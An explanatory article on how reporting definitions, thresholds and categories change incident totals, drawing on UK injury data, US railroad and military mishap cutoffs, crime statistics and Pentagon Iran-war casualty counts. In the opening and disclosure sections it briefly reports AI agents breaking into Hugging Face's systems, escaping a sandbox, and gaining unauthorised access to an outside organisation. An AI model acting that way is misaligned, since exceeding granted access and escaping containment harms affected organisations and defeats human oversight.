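# How Definitions in Incident Reporting Shape the Apparent Safety Record of AI

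## What is an incident record, and where are its boundaries drawn?

An incident record is a collection of accidents, failures or harms that a regulator, industry or research group has counted under a set of rules. Such records exist for workplaces, aircraft, hospitals, cars and now artificial intelligence (AI). People often treat the totals as a measure of safety. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At a hearing on 10 August, a California official said the event "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, the state's law on the most capable AI models, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

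Every incident record leaves out some things that happened. Its rules, usually written for defensible reasons, determine what it leaves out, and readers who do not know those rules can learn little from the total number of incidents. The example of a restaurant kitchen is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

### The basic vocabulary

If a cook is slicing onions and the knife slips, the slip is an event, something that happened at a particular time and place, whether or not anyone wrote it down. If the blade lands on the board a centimetre from the cook's thumb, the slip is also a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The knife's bluntness, which made the slip likely, is a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm, and it was already a hazard while the knife lay in the drawer.

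An incident is an event that a given reporting system counts, and usage varies so much that no narrower definition fits every system. In *Investigating accidents and incidents* (2004), a workbook for employers from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), a cut hand is an "accident". "Incident" covers only what did no harm, which includes near misses and any "undesired circumstance", such as a blunt knife in a drawer. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, uses nearly the opposite definition for AI. Its paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) reserves "AI incident" for events that led to actual harm and places near misses under "AI hazard". Aviation usage is closer to HSE's. *Defining an "AI Incident"*, from the AI Incident Database, gives the example of a small cockpit fire, which is an incident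 if the crew put it out quickly and an accident if it burns one of them first. If two reports each list forty incidents, one may therefore be describing forty injuries and the other forty near misses.

A reporting system also has to choose its unit of count, which could be events, victims, reports or causes. Suppose a kitchen knife's handle snaps and the blade cuts two cooks. That is one event with two victims, and if the manager and the head chef each fill in a form, it is also two reports. If the knife came from a faulty batch that caused ten such accidents across the city, an inspector could record ten events or one cause. All of these units are reasonable, but a total in one can't be compared directly with a total in another. HSE faces a mild form of the problem when employers report the same injury twice, and its statisticians remove the duplicates where they can. The choice is harder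 with AI because one model may be running in thousands of places at once. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsettled whether a recurring failure, or one model harming many people across many deployments, should count as one incident or many.

Comparing counts also requires a measure of exposure, the amount of activity in which harm could have occurred. A rate is the count divided by the exposure. For example, a kitchen with 40 cooks and four cut hands in a year has a higher count than one with 10 cooks and two cut hands, but a lower rate, 10 injuries per 100 cooks against 20. If the 40 cooks each work ten hours a week and the 10 each work forty, however, both kitchens log about 20,000 hours of work a year, and the first has twice as many injuries per hour worked. Which kitchen looks safer therefore depends on whether exposure is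 measured in cooks or in hours.

### Four kinds of boundary

Four kinds of rules determine whether an event is counted in a published total. The most familiar is the severity cutoff, the level of injury, cost or damage above which an event counts. Until April 2012, British employers had to report an injury that kept a worker off normal duties for more than three days; since then, the threshold has been more than seven days. The UK government's press release on the change, *Bringing back common sense to health and safety*, includes the example of a chef who nicked a hand cutting an onion and needed four days to heal, an injury that was reportable under the old rule but not under the new one.

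An event's category determines the heading it is counted under. In October 2013 Britain changed RIDDOR, the regulations that oblige employers to report workplace incidents, by replacing the list of "major" injuries with a list of "specified" ones. HSE's *Effect on RIDDOR statistics following recent legal and system changes* explains that many dislocations and overnight hospital stays dropped out of the more serious category. A cook who dislocates a joint and misses ten days of work may now be counted under "over-seven-day" injuries instead. One who returns after five days may not be counted at all, so a change of category can also change the total. Some categories are not fixed by law. Employers pick their own industry from a drop-down list, and HSE later moves some reports to a more suitable heading based on details such as the injured person's job title. Accommodation is one of the industries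 it corrects this way.

A scope condition limits a reporting duty to certain people, events, places or times, and it can exclude an event of any severity. HSE's annual report on deaths at work, *Work related fatal injuries 2026* (2026), excludes deaths from disease and fatal accidents on any transport system other than rail. Its total therefore omits a restaurant's delivery rider who dies in a road collision during a shift.

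The fourth kind is the disclosure exemption, a rule that allows an event to go unreported or a report to stay out of public view. Its three forms differ greatly in how much information they leave available to outsiders.

Sometimes the authority never collects the information. British employers must still note the chef's four-day injury in their own records, for example in an accident book, but they don't have to report it. A severity cutoff has the same effect here as an exemption would, and in practice the two often overlap. Where nobody has to report, a lack of reports is hard to interpret. In July 2026, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* listed several AI developers, including Meta, that had disclosed no escapes by their models, and cautioned that this did not show that none had happened. Mission Local reported that by early September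 Meta had disclosed that its systems had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation.

In other cases an authority collects the report and keeps it confidential. SB 53 requires developers to notify California's Office of Emergency Services of a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, but KQED points out that this is not the same as telling the public. Researchers outside the office cannot tell whether it has received many reports or none.

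The third form is publication only in aggregate. In July 2025 a committee of the California State Assembly analysed a draft of SB 53 that would have had the attorney general publish a yearly summary of incident reports, "anonymized, and aggregated". In the kitchen example, the city would announce only that its restaurants had 31 knife injuries. That protects the restaurants and the cooks, and gives the public a number. But outsiders cannot recount the injuries under a different definition, check how an official sorted them, or notice that ten came from the same batch of knives.

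### Why every system needs boundaries

Reporting takes time. The UK government expected the 2012 change to remove about 30,000 reports a year and save businesses 10,000 hours, or about twenty minutes a report. That is a small burden for any one restaurant, and some would think it worthwhile to know about the injury. Across a whole economy, though, no regulator can ask for a twenty-minute report on every minor cut.

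Someone then has to review the reports, and reviewers have limited time. HSE checks the record of every death individually before it publishes. Other injuries are too numerous for this, so it reviews samples and automates the rest. Employers reported 58,298 non-fatal injuries in 2025/26, compared with 126 workers killed in accidents, according to Ingham (2026) in *Workplace injuries and ill health cost Great Britain £24.6bn a year*. Sidhu and colleagues note that a wider duty to report AI incidents may likewise add to the load on the companies that file reports and the authorities that receive them, particularly if somebody has to review each report by hand.

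A fixed cutoff discards some information, but it makes kitchens' records comparable because every kitchen leaves out the same kind of incident. Without one, each manager would decide what to report, and a conscientious kitchen that logged every scratch would look more dangerous than a careless one that didn't. Comparability is also a reason to settle definitions early. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, argue that countries should align their AI reporting before they build separate schemes, since doing it afterwards would be costly and inefficient.

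Drawing or moving a boundary is therefore not evidence of concealment. Britain made its 2012 change fairly openly. Ministers announced it, gave their reasons and predicted that reports would fall by around 30 per cent. HSE later put the effect at around 29 per cent, and it warns readers not to compare the old and new series directly. Someone who sees only a chart of the totals could still conclude that British workplaces had suddenly become safer, but the information needed to correct that mistake is public.

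A severity cutoff that makes good sense for rationing an inspector's time can remove the evidence that would do most to prevent the next injury. HSE tells employers that it is often "pure luck" whether a dangerous condition ends in a near miss or an injury, and that each is equally worth investigating. Near misses are also easier to investigate, because there is no injured person, no grieving family and less fear of a lawsuit. In the workbook's example, one witness admits after a near miss to turning the wrong valve because the valves all look the same, while another, whose colleague has been scalded, says they have no idea how it happened. From the first answer, the employer learns that the valves need marking.

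### The record and the risk behind it

A safety record is a set of published figures, while safety depends on the underlying risk, which HSE describes as a combination of how likely an undesirable event is and how bad its effects would be. A kitchen can have a clean record and still be dangerous, for example if a blunt knife slips every day but by luck has never cut anyone.

Britain counts workplace injuries from both employers' reports under RIDDOR and workers' answers to the Labour Force Survey, which makes it a useful place to measure the gap between the two. Ingham reports that the 2025/26 figures were 688,000 injured workers in the survey and 58,298 injuries reported by employers, a ratio of nearly twelve to one.

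The severity cutoff appears to account for far more of that gap than employers' failure to report injuries that they should. For the previous year, 2024/25, HSE's figures are 680,000 injuries from the survey and 59,219 from employers. About 556,000 of the 680,000 involved no more than seven days' absence, so most of those fell below the cutoff (an injury on the "specified" list is reportable however short the absence). The other 124,000 involved longer absences. HSE estimates that employers report only about half of the injuries they should, and half of 124,000 is close to the number they did report. The match is rough, since the survey covers all workers, while the employers' figure covers only employees and excludes railways, offshore sites and workplaces under the nuclear regulator.

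The two series also show different trends. According to HSE, the rate of injuries that employers report has been falling, to 209 per 100,000 employees in 2024/25. The survey rate was 2,070 per 100,000 workers and has stayed near its pre-pandemic level of 2018/19 for three years. Someone could therefore truthfully report either a decline or little change, depending on which series they used.

The survey is a more reliable guide than the employers' reports to the level of injury, because it includes injuries that led to no time off, avoids the employers' under-reporting, and is unaffected by changes in the law. But it depends on what people remember and choose to mention, and it counts only injuries, so, like the employers' reports, it leaves out the knife that slipped and missed. The employers' reports contain more detail about each injury, which makes them more useful for working out what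 went wrong. Deaths are much harder to overlook than cuts, but there are only about 126 a year, so chance alone would typically move the annual count by about eleven in either direction, even if the underlying risk stayed the same.

Uneven reporting can also distort comparisons within a single record. HSE cautions that some industries may report a much larger share of their injuries than others. If restaurant and factory workers were hurt equally often, but restaurants reported one injury in three and factories two in three, factories would look twice as dangerous in the official figures.

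## How can a total change when safety has not?

In 1951 the Philadelphia police reported 16,773 major crimes, and in 1953 they reported 28,560. The 70 per cent increase came from better records, not a crime wave. *Getting the Crime Rate Down* (Seidman and Couzens, 1974) repeats the usual explanation, which is that a new police commissioner found that officers had faked their records for years to keep the figures low, and set up a central reporting system. One district in the city centre had handled 5,000 more complaints than it had recorded.

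A new definition is enough to change a total in this way, even if nobody fakes anything. Simple arithmetic gives a fair idea of how far the total will move. The numbers below are invented, except those credited to a source.

### Moving a cutoff, and leaving one alone

Suppose an air fleet has 100 accidents a year that cost more than $1 million each, and the authority counts only those. If it raises the cutoff to $2 million, the new total depends on how quickly accidents thin out as they get more expensive. A simple way to describe this is a power law, in which the share of accidents costing more than an amount t falls as t to the power of minus a. The larger a is, the rarer expensive accidents are compared with cheap ones. The count under a new cutoff is then:

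new count = old count × (new cutoff ÷ old cutoff)^(−a)

If a is 1, doubling the cutoff to $2 million halves the fleet's count from 100 accidents to 50. Raising the cutoff again to $2.5 million reduces the count to 40, a fall of a fifth. The aircraft, the crews and the crashes are the same throughout. Real costs follow a power law only roughly, and a differs from one kind of accident to another, so the result should be checked for other values of a.

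| What happens | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cutoff doubles | −29% | −50% | −75% |
| The cutoff rises by a quarter | −11% | −20% | −36% |
| The cutoff stays the same through ten years of 4% cost inflation | +22% | +48% | +119% |

When a cutoff stays fixed while prices rise, more accidents reach it. At 4% inflation a year, a repair that cost $676,000 ten years ago costs $1 million today. A fixed $1 million cutoff therefore includes accidents that it used to exclude, and with a = 1 the fleet's total rises from 100 to 148. More complicated equipment has a similar effect. A bird strike on an F-35 can fall into a higher accident class than one on an older F-16 because the repair costs much more, according to Air Force Times' *Fighter accidents rose in 2019 despite overall decline in mishap rates* (2020).

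Raising a cutoff can therefore be a correction. If the authority raised it from $1 million to $1.48 million after those ten years, the count would return to 100, and the first and last years would be comparable. The whole series would still appear to show ten years of steady deterioration followed by a sudden improvement, even though safety had not changed.

Many systems also have a floor, a type of event that counts whatever it costs. For example, the U.S. Air Force's *Aviation Class A Mishaps* puts an accident in the most serious class if it costs $2 million or more, or if it kills someone, permanently and totally disables someone, or destroys an aircraft. A floor reduces the effect of moving the cutoff because those events stay in the total. If 30 of the fleet's 100 accidents are fatal, only the other 70 depend on cost. Doubling the cutoff leaves 30 + 35 = 65 accidents, a fall of 35% instead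 of 50%. Ten years of inflation would raise the total by about 34% instead of 48%.

### The American railroads' damage threshold

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), a US regulator, has estimated this kind of effect for a real cutoff. Railroads must report a collision, derailment, fire or similar event to the FRA if the damage to trains and track exceeds a threshold, which was $10,700 in 2018. The FRA adjusts the threshold for wages and equipment prices so that each year's total covers accidents above the same real cost. When it left the threshold at $10,500 from 2014 to 2016, the railroads' trade association complained that the accident statistics were losing their value.

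The adjustment formula used the change in points on an equipment price index, which had started at 100 in 1982, when it should have used the percentage change from the previous year. By 2018 the index stood at about 203, so a rise of four points was an increase of 2%, but the formula treated it as 4%. Each year's threshold was the starting point for the next, so the errors accumulated. In its 2019 proposal, *Revision of Method for Calculating Monetary Threshold for Reporting Rail Equipment Accidents/Incidents*, the FRA calculated that the formula, followed strictly, would have set the 2018 threshold at $11,400, compared with $10,000 if this one mistake were corrected. If the formula had been left in place, it would have kept raising the threshold faster than costs rose, and the railroads would have seemed to be getting safer.

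The FRA's final rule of the same title (2020) corrected the formula and based it on a full year of prices instead of three months. To predict how many more reports the lower threshold would produce, the FRA had to estimate the number of unreported accidents. It sorted the accidents from 2014 to 2018 that cost between the old threshold and $12,000 into $100 bands, and found an average of about eight a year in each band. It then assumed that the accidents just below the old threshold were a "mirror image," with about eight a year in each band there too.

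The FRA then forecast the threshold under both formulas for 2019 to 2028. For 2020 the old formula gave $12,329 and the new one $10,807, a gap of $1,522. That gap covers a little over 15 bands, or 122 extra reports at eight accidents a band. The same calculation gave 116 for 2019 and 164 for 2028, with an average of 140 over the ten years. Railroads had been reporting about 1,850 such accidents a year, so the FRA expected a rise of roughly 7.5%.

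The estimate is rough. The number of accidents in a single band in a single year ranged from 1 to 19. If cheaper accidents are more common even over so narrow a range, the mirror-image assumption undercounts them. But the FRA noted that its forecast might be too high, because it started from the thresholds the old formula would have produced rather than the lower ones the agency had published. Railroads keep their own records of many accidents below the threshold, so a direct count would have been possible in principle.

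The formula for moving a cutoff can still be applied to these real figures. The new thresholds were about 13% lower on average and the expected rise in reports was 7.5%, which implies an a of about 0.5. With that value, doubling the railroads' threshold would reduce the number of reported accidents by about 29%, rather than the 50% predicted by assuming a = 1.

### Estimates that settle just below the line

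The cutoff may also affect how people estimate costs, which the arithmetic so far leaves out. The person who estimates the damage often works for the organisation that would have to report it, and repair costs are uncertain enough to leave some choice in the figure. If the cutoff is $10,700, an estimate of $10,600 avoids a report.

Seidman and Couzens measured this behaviour in the crime figures for Washington, D.C. At the time, the FBI's index of seven serious crimes included thefts only if the property was worth $50 or more. The police decided what it was worth, usually without being able to see it. President Nixon had made crime in the capital a test of his policies, and Jerry Wilson, who became police chief in August 1969, had reportedly threatened to replace commanders who did not reduce crime. A newspaper reporter then found thefts that the police had valued at about $49 but for which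 insurers had paid several hundred dollars more.

A few bad valuations prove little, since mistakes happen under any chief. Seidman and Couzens therefore compared thefts above $50 with thefts below it to see whether the pattern had changed. The two had risen and fallen together since at least 1962. From July 1967 to August 1969, the number of larger thefts explained about 81% of the monthly variation in smaller ones. After Wilson's appointment, it explained less than 9%. In large American cities generally, inflation was pushing a growing share of thefts over the fixed $50 line. In Washington that share had been growing too, but it dropped sharply in 1970.

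The police had another explanation. Stations used to record petty thefts in local complaint books, alongside dog bites. Wilson had abolished the books, so more small thefts were reaching the official figures. Seidman and Couzens tested this by removing all thefts under $5, and the pattern hardly changed.

An accounting firm's audit provided more direct evidence. The auditors sampled thefts that the police had valued at between $35 and $65. In the year to June 1970, 41% of these were valued below $50. The share rose to 54% the next year and 64% the year after. The auditors then revalued the property and found 74 errors, of which 64 had made the theft look less serious and only nine had made it look more serious. Honest mistakes should be more evenly split. With the errors corrected, the shares were 32%, 48% and 43%, so they no longer rose every year.

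This is good evidence that officers were undervaluing property, but weaker evidence of when they started. The audit began after Wilson had taken over, so there is no earlier year to compare it with. About half the errors came from the final year, when the forms also gave the victim's own valuation and mistakes were easier to find. Seidman and Couzens concluded that undervaluation caused at least part of Washington's fall in recorded crime, but said there was no way to work out precisely what honest figures would have been. They looked more casually at 29 other cities and saw a similar pattern in six of them, including Baltimore.

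A cluster of thefts below the cutoff is visible because the police recorded thefts on both sides of it. Accidents below the cutoff usually aren't reported to the regulator, so the only visible sign of understated costs would be a shortage just above it. The FRA's bands show no such shortage. The first $100 above the threshold contained an average of 8.4 accidents a year, slightly more than the overall average of 7.8. This is evidence against railroads widely understating costs by a few hundred dollars, but it is based on only 42 accidents and would not reveal railroads that understated costs by much more. *Railroad Safety* (1989), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, had found that all five railroads the GAO visited were under-reporting accidents and injuries, understating damage costs or lost workdays, or keeping too little information for anyone to tell.

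Not all cutoffs produce lasting clusters. *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation* examined American companies whose publicly held shares were worth about $75 million, the cutoff between lighter and heavier regulation. It detected no cluster below the cutoff before the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on company accounts. A modest cluster appeared from 2003 to 2009, then almost disappeared. The study suggests that the strength of the incentive matters and can change over time, although it looked at company size rather than the cost of accidents. When a regulator moves a cutoff, the cluster may therefore move too, and the count can change by more or less than the formula predicts.

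### Moving events between categories

A total can also change while every cutoff stays the same, if events move from one category to another. Suppose a regulator receives reports of 1,000 minor events and 50 serious ones in a year. If its staff wrongly classify 2% of the minor events as serious, the serious total rises by 40%, from 50 to 70. The minor total falls by only 2%, to 980, which few people would notice.

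Mistakes in the other direction do not cancel this out, because wrongly putting 2% of the serious events in the minor category would remove just one. To bring the serious total back to 50, staff would have to misfile 20 of the 50 serious events, or 40%. Misclassification distorts the counts of rare, severe events most because milder events are much more numerous, so misfiling even a small share of them can add a large proportion to the severe count. Journalists and politicians also watch these counts most closely.

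Splitting a category can also lower the headline figure. Suppose a regulator divides its 50 serious events into 15 "critical" and 35 "major" ones. If its press release has always led with the most serious category, the headline figure drops from 50 to 15, although the total is still 50. The split may be sensible, since it separates the worst events from the rest, but anyone comparing the headline with the previous year's would see a fall of 70%.

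Merging categories can also hide changes. Seidman and Couzens criticised the FBI's index for counting a murder and a $50 theft as one crime each. Washington's index total for 1970 was 59,311 crimes, including 221 murders, so if murders had doubled, the index would have risen by less than half a per cent. In 1973 the FBI dropped the $50 cutoff and began counting every theft. This removed the reason to undervalue stolen property, but the theft of a 15-cent chocolate bar then counted as much as a murder.

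### Changing the unit, and dividing by exposure

Changing the unit of count can greatly change an incident total even when safety stays the same. Suppose a faulty software update stops ten machines, each stoppage injures three people, and two departments report every stoppage. The year's total is 1 if the regulator counts causes, 10 if it counts stoppages, 20 if it counts reports and 30 if it counts victims. If it stops counting duplicate reports, its total falls from 20 to 10. The ratios between these counts can also change from year to year. If each of the ten stoppages had a different cause, there would be 10 causes instead of 1, so a conversion factor from one year may be badly wrong for another.

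Rates have these problems too. Dividing by exposure corrects for changes in the amount of activity, but a change of definition alters the count being divided, so the rate changes in the same proportion. A fleet with 100 accidents in a million flying hours has a rate of 10 per 100,000 hours. If the authority doubles the cutoff and the count falls to 50, the rate falls to 5, even if the fleet has recorded its hours accurately. One reason the FRA gave for correcting its threshold was to allow valid comparisons of accident rates between years.

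## How did changed categories alter US military casualty and accident figures?

The US Department of Defense has changed the rules for its published counts of casualties and aircraft accidents. In July 2026 it moved four deaths and dozens of injuries out of the official total for the Iran war. It also raised the cost threshold for the most serious class of aircraft accident in 1989, 2009 and 2019. In 2009 officials ordered a correction that kept the old and new figures comparable.

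### What the casualty database includes

The Defense Casualty Analysis System (DCAS) is the Pentagon's main public record of American military casualties. The Pentagon compiles it from data that the armed services submit, and it lists recent casualties under named operations. Operation Epic Fury was the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026.

DCAS includes both hostile deaths, from enemy action, and non-hostile deaths, from accidents or illness. Of the first 14 Americans to die in the war, seven died in enemy attacks and seven in two aircraft crashes, according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon reveals hundreds of new Iran war casualties*.

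The database is narrower for injuries than for deaths, listing only troops "wounded in action". Straight Arrow News' *The Iran war death toll is rising* notes that department policy defines this broadly, to include concussion from a blast and other injuries from hostile action. But accidental injuries don't count, even in a war zone. On 12 March, a fire on the aircraft carrier USS Gerald R. Ford, which was flying missions around the clock, left more than 200 sailors needing treatment for smoke inhalation or cuts. The database omits them, as The Intercept's *The Pentagon Found a New Way to Undercount U.S. Casualties in Iran* (2026) pointed out, though it would have counted any who died.

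The Intercept reported that the official count of dead and wounded was 704 in early August, and that it would exceed 900 if it included the known omissions. The sailors account for most of the difference. Whether 704 is an undercount therefore depends largely on whether the war's casualties include anyone hurt while fighting it or only those hurt by the enemy.

The War Horse, a news organisation that covers the military, obtained records under the Freedom of Information Act that list more than 400 casualties between 28 February and 8 April, the day of the first ceasefire. The Intercept's figures imply that DCAS had about 385 dead and wounded on that date, so the two sources roughly agree, although they use different units. Each of The War Horse's records is a casualty incident, so someone injured twice appears twice. The records also list only 64 navy casualties, so they too must leave out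 most of the Ford's sailors.

According to The War Horse's records, at least 17 of the casualties had life-threatening injuries and at least 170 had head trauma. Seventy casualties occurred on 18 March alone, a toll the Pentagon never reported. DCAS published only monthly totals, so readers could not have found that day's count there.

### Eighteen deaths, then fourteen

The ceasefire broke down in early July. Iran struck three merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz on 7 July, and American forces responded with air strikes. On 17 July an Iranian missile killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan, and a fourth died soon afterwards in Iraq during the controlled detonation of an Iranian drone. The table shows what DCAS listed for the war before and after the Pentagon changed its categories.

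| Date in 2026 | Dead | Wounded | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | 18 | 482 | Epic Fury |
| 22–23 July | 14 | 420 | Epic Fury |
| 25–26 July | 14 + 4 = 18 | 417 + 207 = 624 | Epic Fury + Overseas Operations |
| August | 18 | 757 | Both |
| September | 18 | 820 | Both |
| 9 October | 21 | 865 | Both |

The four July deaths disappeared from the Iran war death toll on Wednesday 22 July (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. troops killed recently were moved from the Iran war death toll*) or Thursday 23 July (ABC News, 2026, *Pentagon lowers count of Iran war dead and wounded*). Pentagon spokesmen blamed "temporary data disruptions". That weekend, the four soldiers reappeared by name under a new category, "Overseas Operations", for casualties since 7 July.

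Anyone who looked only at the Epic Fury page would now have missed 22% of the deaths and 33% of the wounded. But the same update increased the total number of wounded disclosed for the war. Of the 207 wounded in the new category, 65 came from the Epic Fury list, which fell from 482 to 417, and the other 142 had not been listed before.

Adding the two pages together restores the 18 deaths, which nobody disputed. The total for the wounded is less certain. Toropin reported that it was unclear whether all 207 were hurt in the Iran conflict, and the Pentagon did not answer when ABC News asked how it defined "Overseas Operations". The category could in principle include people wounded on other missions in the region.

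### Why the new category began on 7 July

The Pentagon eventually told the New York Times, in an explanation The Intercept quoted, that it now classified casualties in the Middle East under overseas operations because Epic Fury had concluded. This makes some sense, since in a database organised by operation, casualties that occur after an operation ends have to be recorded under another category.

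But the administration had been saying since May that Epic Fury was over, so a category for everything after the operation should have started then, unless the Pentagon was using a different end date. Task & Purpose reported that the Pentagon treated 7 July as the end of Epic Fury. The technical fault explanation is harder to accept. Task & Purpose reported that on the same Thursday that a spokesman blamed data disruptions, other defence officials indicated that they were reclassifying the July casualties because of the ceasefire.

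Critics saw a legal motive. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to end military action within 60 days unless Congress authorises it. Congress had not authorised the war, and critics put the deadline at 1 May. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in April that the ceasefire had paused or stopped the 60-day clock. On 10 July President Trump formally notified Congress that hostilities had resumed. According to Army Times, officials believed this position would restart the clock. A new 60-day period would have run until early September.

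In a letter to Hegseth on 4 August, House Oversight Democrats (2026) pointed out that the new casualty category and the supposed new clock began on the same date. They said this raised the possibility that the department had created the category to support an illegal continuation of the war. ABC News' *Pentagon quietly updates how it categorizes Iran war casualties* (2026) quoted Republican congressman Thomas Massie, who called it an "absurd ruse" to pretend there had been two Iran wars. The article also described splitting one war's casualties into phases as unprecedented.

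An unnamed government official told The Intercept that the Pentagon had designed the change to conceal the number of wounded, but also thought incompetence had added to the confusion. The shared date is good evidence that the category followed the administration's legal position, but weaker evidence of an intention to hide casualties, since the Pentagon publicly reported 142 more wounded at the same time. Trump undercut the idea of two separate wars when he wrote on 21 July that 18 people had died in the "Iran Military Conflict", a figure that included the four July deaths.

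### Injuries that the Pentagon did not announce

Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, also announced casualties, but its announcements were more selective than the database. In the week before the fatal attack in Jordan, Iran had struck American forces there three other times, injuring dozens of troops. The Pentagon disclosed none of those attacks, according to *Pentagon withheld dozens of U.S. military injuries in Iran war* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. A military official told the Times that Central Command did not have to release information about injured troops, especially when they quickly returned to duty.

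Another official said that publicity could help Iran aim its missiles and drones. That is a reasonable argument against promptly announcing that a strike on a particular base injured 30 people, but a much less persuasive one against publishing a monthly total with no locations. The Biden administration had typically reported how many troops were injured when Iran-backed militias attacked American bases in Syria and Iraq.

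Leaving out troops who soon return to duty can remove nearly all the injuries from a casualty count. On 20 July the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that nearly 100 service members had been injured since 7 July and that 96% of them were back at work. If Central Command had announced only those not yet back at work, the public would have heard of about four injured service members.

Parnell described most of the injuries as minor concussions, from which most people recover fully. But a quick return to duty does not reliably show that a head injury is minor, because the effects may not appear for weeks or months. An army colonel who was at a desk in Kuwait when a drone hit the building on 1 March told The War Horse of persistent headaches and vision problems since the attack.

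Senator Kelly (2026) and eleven other senators wrote to Hegseth on 23 July to ask how quickly an injured person had to return to duty for Central Command to leave out the injury. They also noticed that on 21 July, the day after Parnell's statement, the database's monthly table still showed nobody wounded in July. By the weekend the Pentagon had listed 207. The senators asked for definitions of "injury", "wounded in action" and "casualty" because the department had said its wounded total included injuries "entirely unrelated to combat operations". If so, it is hard to see why the total excluded the Ford's sailors.

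### What happened after August

The number of wounded kept rising, from 757 in August to 865 on 9 October. Novara Media's *More US Soldiers Have Died in Iran War Than Pentagon Previously Admitted* (2026) observed that there had been a lull in the fighting for many weeks by then. Many of the additions were therefore probably older injuries that reached the database late, perhaps including concussions that took time to diagnose. A month-by-month chart of the published totals would show when the Pentagon added casualties, which may be long after the injuries happened.

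If the Epic Fury page still listed 417 wounded in October, the other 448, more than half of the war's wounded, were listed under the generic name "Overseas Operations".

The number of deaths was also in dispute. *US troop deaths in Iran war exceed Pentagon count* (Shakil and Acharya, 2026) describes a Washington Post report of 18 September that at least 22 service members had died, four more than in the public database. The Post cited officials familiar with the department's internal casualty data. Hegseth called the report fake, and the Post stood by it. According to The Dispute Index's *Is the Pentagon's public count of U.S. military deaths* (2026), one of the officials had put the figure at 23 but said that not all the additional deaths were directly tied to the conflict. The two sides may therefore have been counting different things. The Post did not publish a list of names that would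 settle the matter.

Three weeks later the Pentagon raised its own total to 21 deaths, 11 hostile and 10 non-hostile. One of the additions was Major Sorffly Davius of the New York Army National Guard, who had died in Kuwait on 6 March. The Pentagon had announced his death that month, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had honoured him by name. But the military at first said he had been part of another operation, so it did not count him among the Epic Fury deaths for six months. According to a later National Guard news release, his division's headquarters had begun combat operations when Epic Fury started.

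The omission came to light partly because the Pentagon had recently added tables to its website that split casualties into finer categories. The entry for non-hostile deaths from illness or injury under Epic Fury was zero. Turse (2026) reports in *Pentagon Finally Counts an Iran War Death* that The Intercept told a spokeswoman this could not be right. Three days later the entry changed to one. The error would have been harder for outsiders to demonstrate if the Pentagon had published only a single figure for all deaths.

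The totals were still 21 dead and 865 wounded on 19 October, according to *Latest Pentagon casualty report for Middle East operations against Iran* (Richardson, 2026).

### The cost of a Class A accident

The department has been changing its definitions for aircraft accidents, which it calls mishaps, for longer. Class A, the most serious category, includes fatal crashes and certain other accidents at any cost, but the rest count only if their cost is above a cutoff. In 1989, the department doubled that cutoff from $500,000 to $1 million.

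In October 2009 the Department of Defense doubled the minimum cost of a Class A accident again, to $2 million. In the memo announcing the change, *Revision to Cost Thresholds for Accident Severity Classification* (2009), the under secretary responsible explained that the 1989 increase had allowed for the growing cost of military systems, and that the armed services had asked for another. He also set the minimum at $500,000 for Class B and $50,000 for Class C. The new amounts applied from the start of the US government's fiscal year on 1 October, so that no year's figures would mix two definitions.

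The department had promised to cut its accident rates by 75% from their fiscal 2002 level by the end of fiscal 2012. Raising the cutoff three years before that deadline would have reduced the count of Class A accidents without any improvement in safety, so the memo required every part of the department to recalculate its 2002 rates under the new cost thresholds.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a service had 100 Class A accidents in 2002, 30 of which would not have qualified under the $2 million cutoff. If it flew the same number of hours in both years, a 75% cut from the original baseline would allow it 25 accidents in 2012. The same cut from the recalculated baseline of 70 would allow only 17 or 18. Without the correction, the service could have met its target with over 40% more Class A accidents.

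### The F-35 and the argument for a higher cutoff

Ten years later, the department was considering another increase, largely because of the F-35 fighter. Each F-35 cost about $90 million to $115 million in 2019, depending on the version, and its coatings and sensors were so expensive that even a towing accident could reach Class A, Military Times reported. Major General John Rauch, the Air Force's chief of safety, said the service wanted to be sure it was "categorizing the right thing".

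How the military pays for repairs can also affect an accident's class. When a bird or loose debris damages an engine on a V-22 Osprey, the Air Force replaces the engine under a contract with Rolls-Royce, which repairs the damaged one later. The recorded cost can put the accident in Class B, although a repair at a military depot might have kept it in Class C. In fiscal 2019 the Osprey had the Air Force's highest combined rate of Class A and B accidents, and Military Times reported that the Air Force Safety Center attributed this largely to the contract.

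These are good reasons to adjust the cutoff, but Rauch also thought that simply doubling it might hide a growing problem in an older fleet, because the same cutoff applies to old, cheaper aircraft as to an F-35. Dan Grazier of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, worried that smaller accidents, which former defence secretary Jim Mattis had called "leading indicators", would receive less attention if fewer of them counted as major. In 2018, Military Times had found that accidents involving fighters, bombers and tankers had risen by almost 40% since fiscal 2013, an increase that included many less serious accidents.

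In October 2019, the start of fiscal 2020, the cutoffs rose to $2.5 million for Class A, $600,000 for Class B and $60,000 for Class C. The Class A increase was 25% over ten years, or about 2.3% a year, which looks more like an adjustment for inflation than an attempt to remove the F-35's minor accidents from the class. Rauch said even the new amounts might not fully reflect the cost of repairing newer aircraft.

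### Did the new cutoff lower the 2019 figures?

In 2019, Rauch asked how anyone would compare fiscal 2020 with fiscal 2018. The published figures for 2019, the last year under the old cutoffs, suggest the Air Force did not repeat the 2009 solution, at least in the numbers it gave journalists.

In early 2020, Military Times reported that the Air Force's crewed aircraft had 22 Class A accidents, 35 Class B and 610 Class C in fiscal 2019. A year later, Air Force Times reported 20, 34 and 610 for the same year. The Class A total may have dropped because the Air Force reclassified the year's accidents under the new cutoffs and two of them had cost between $2 million and $2.5 million.

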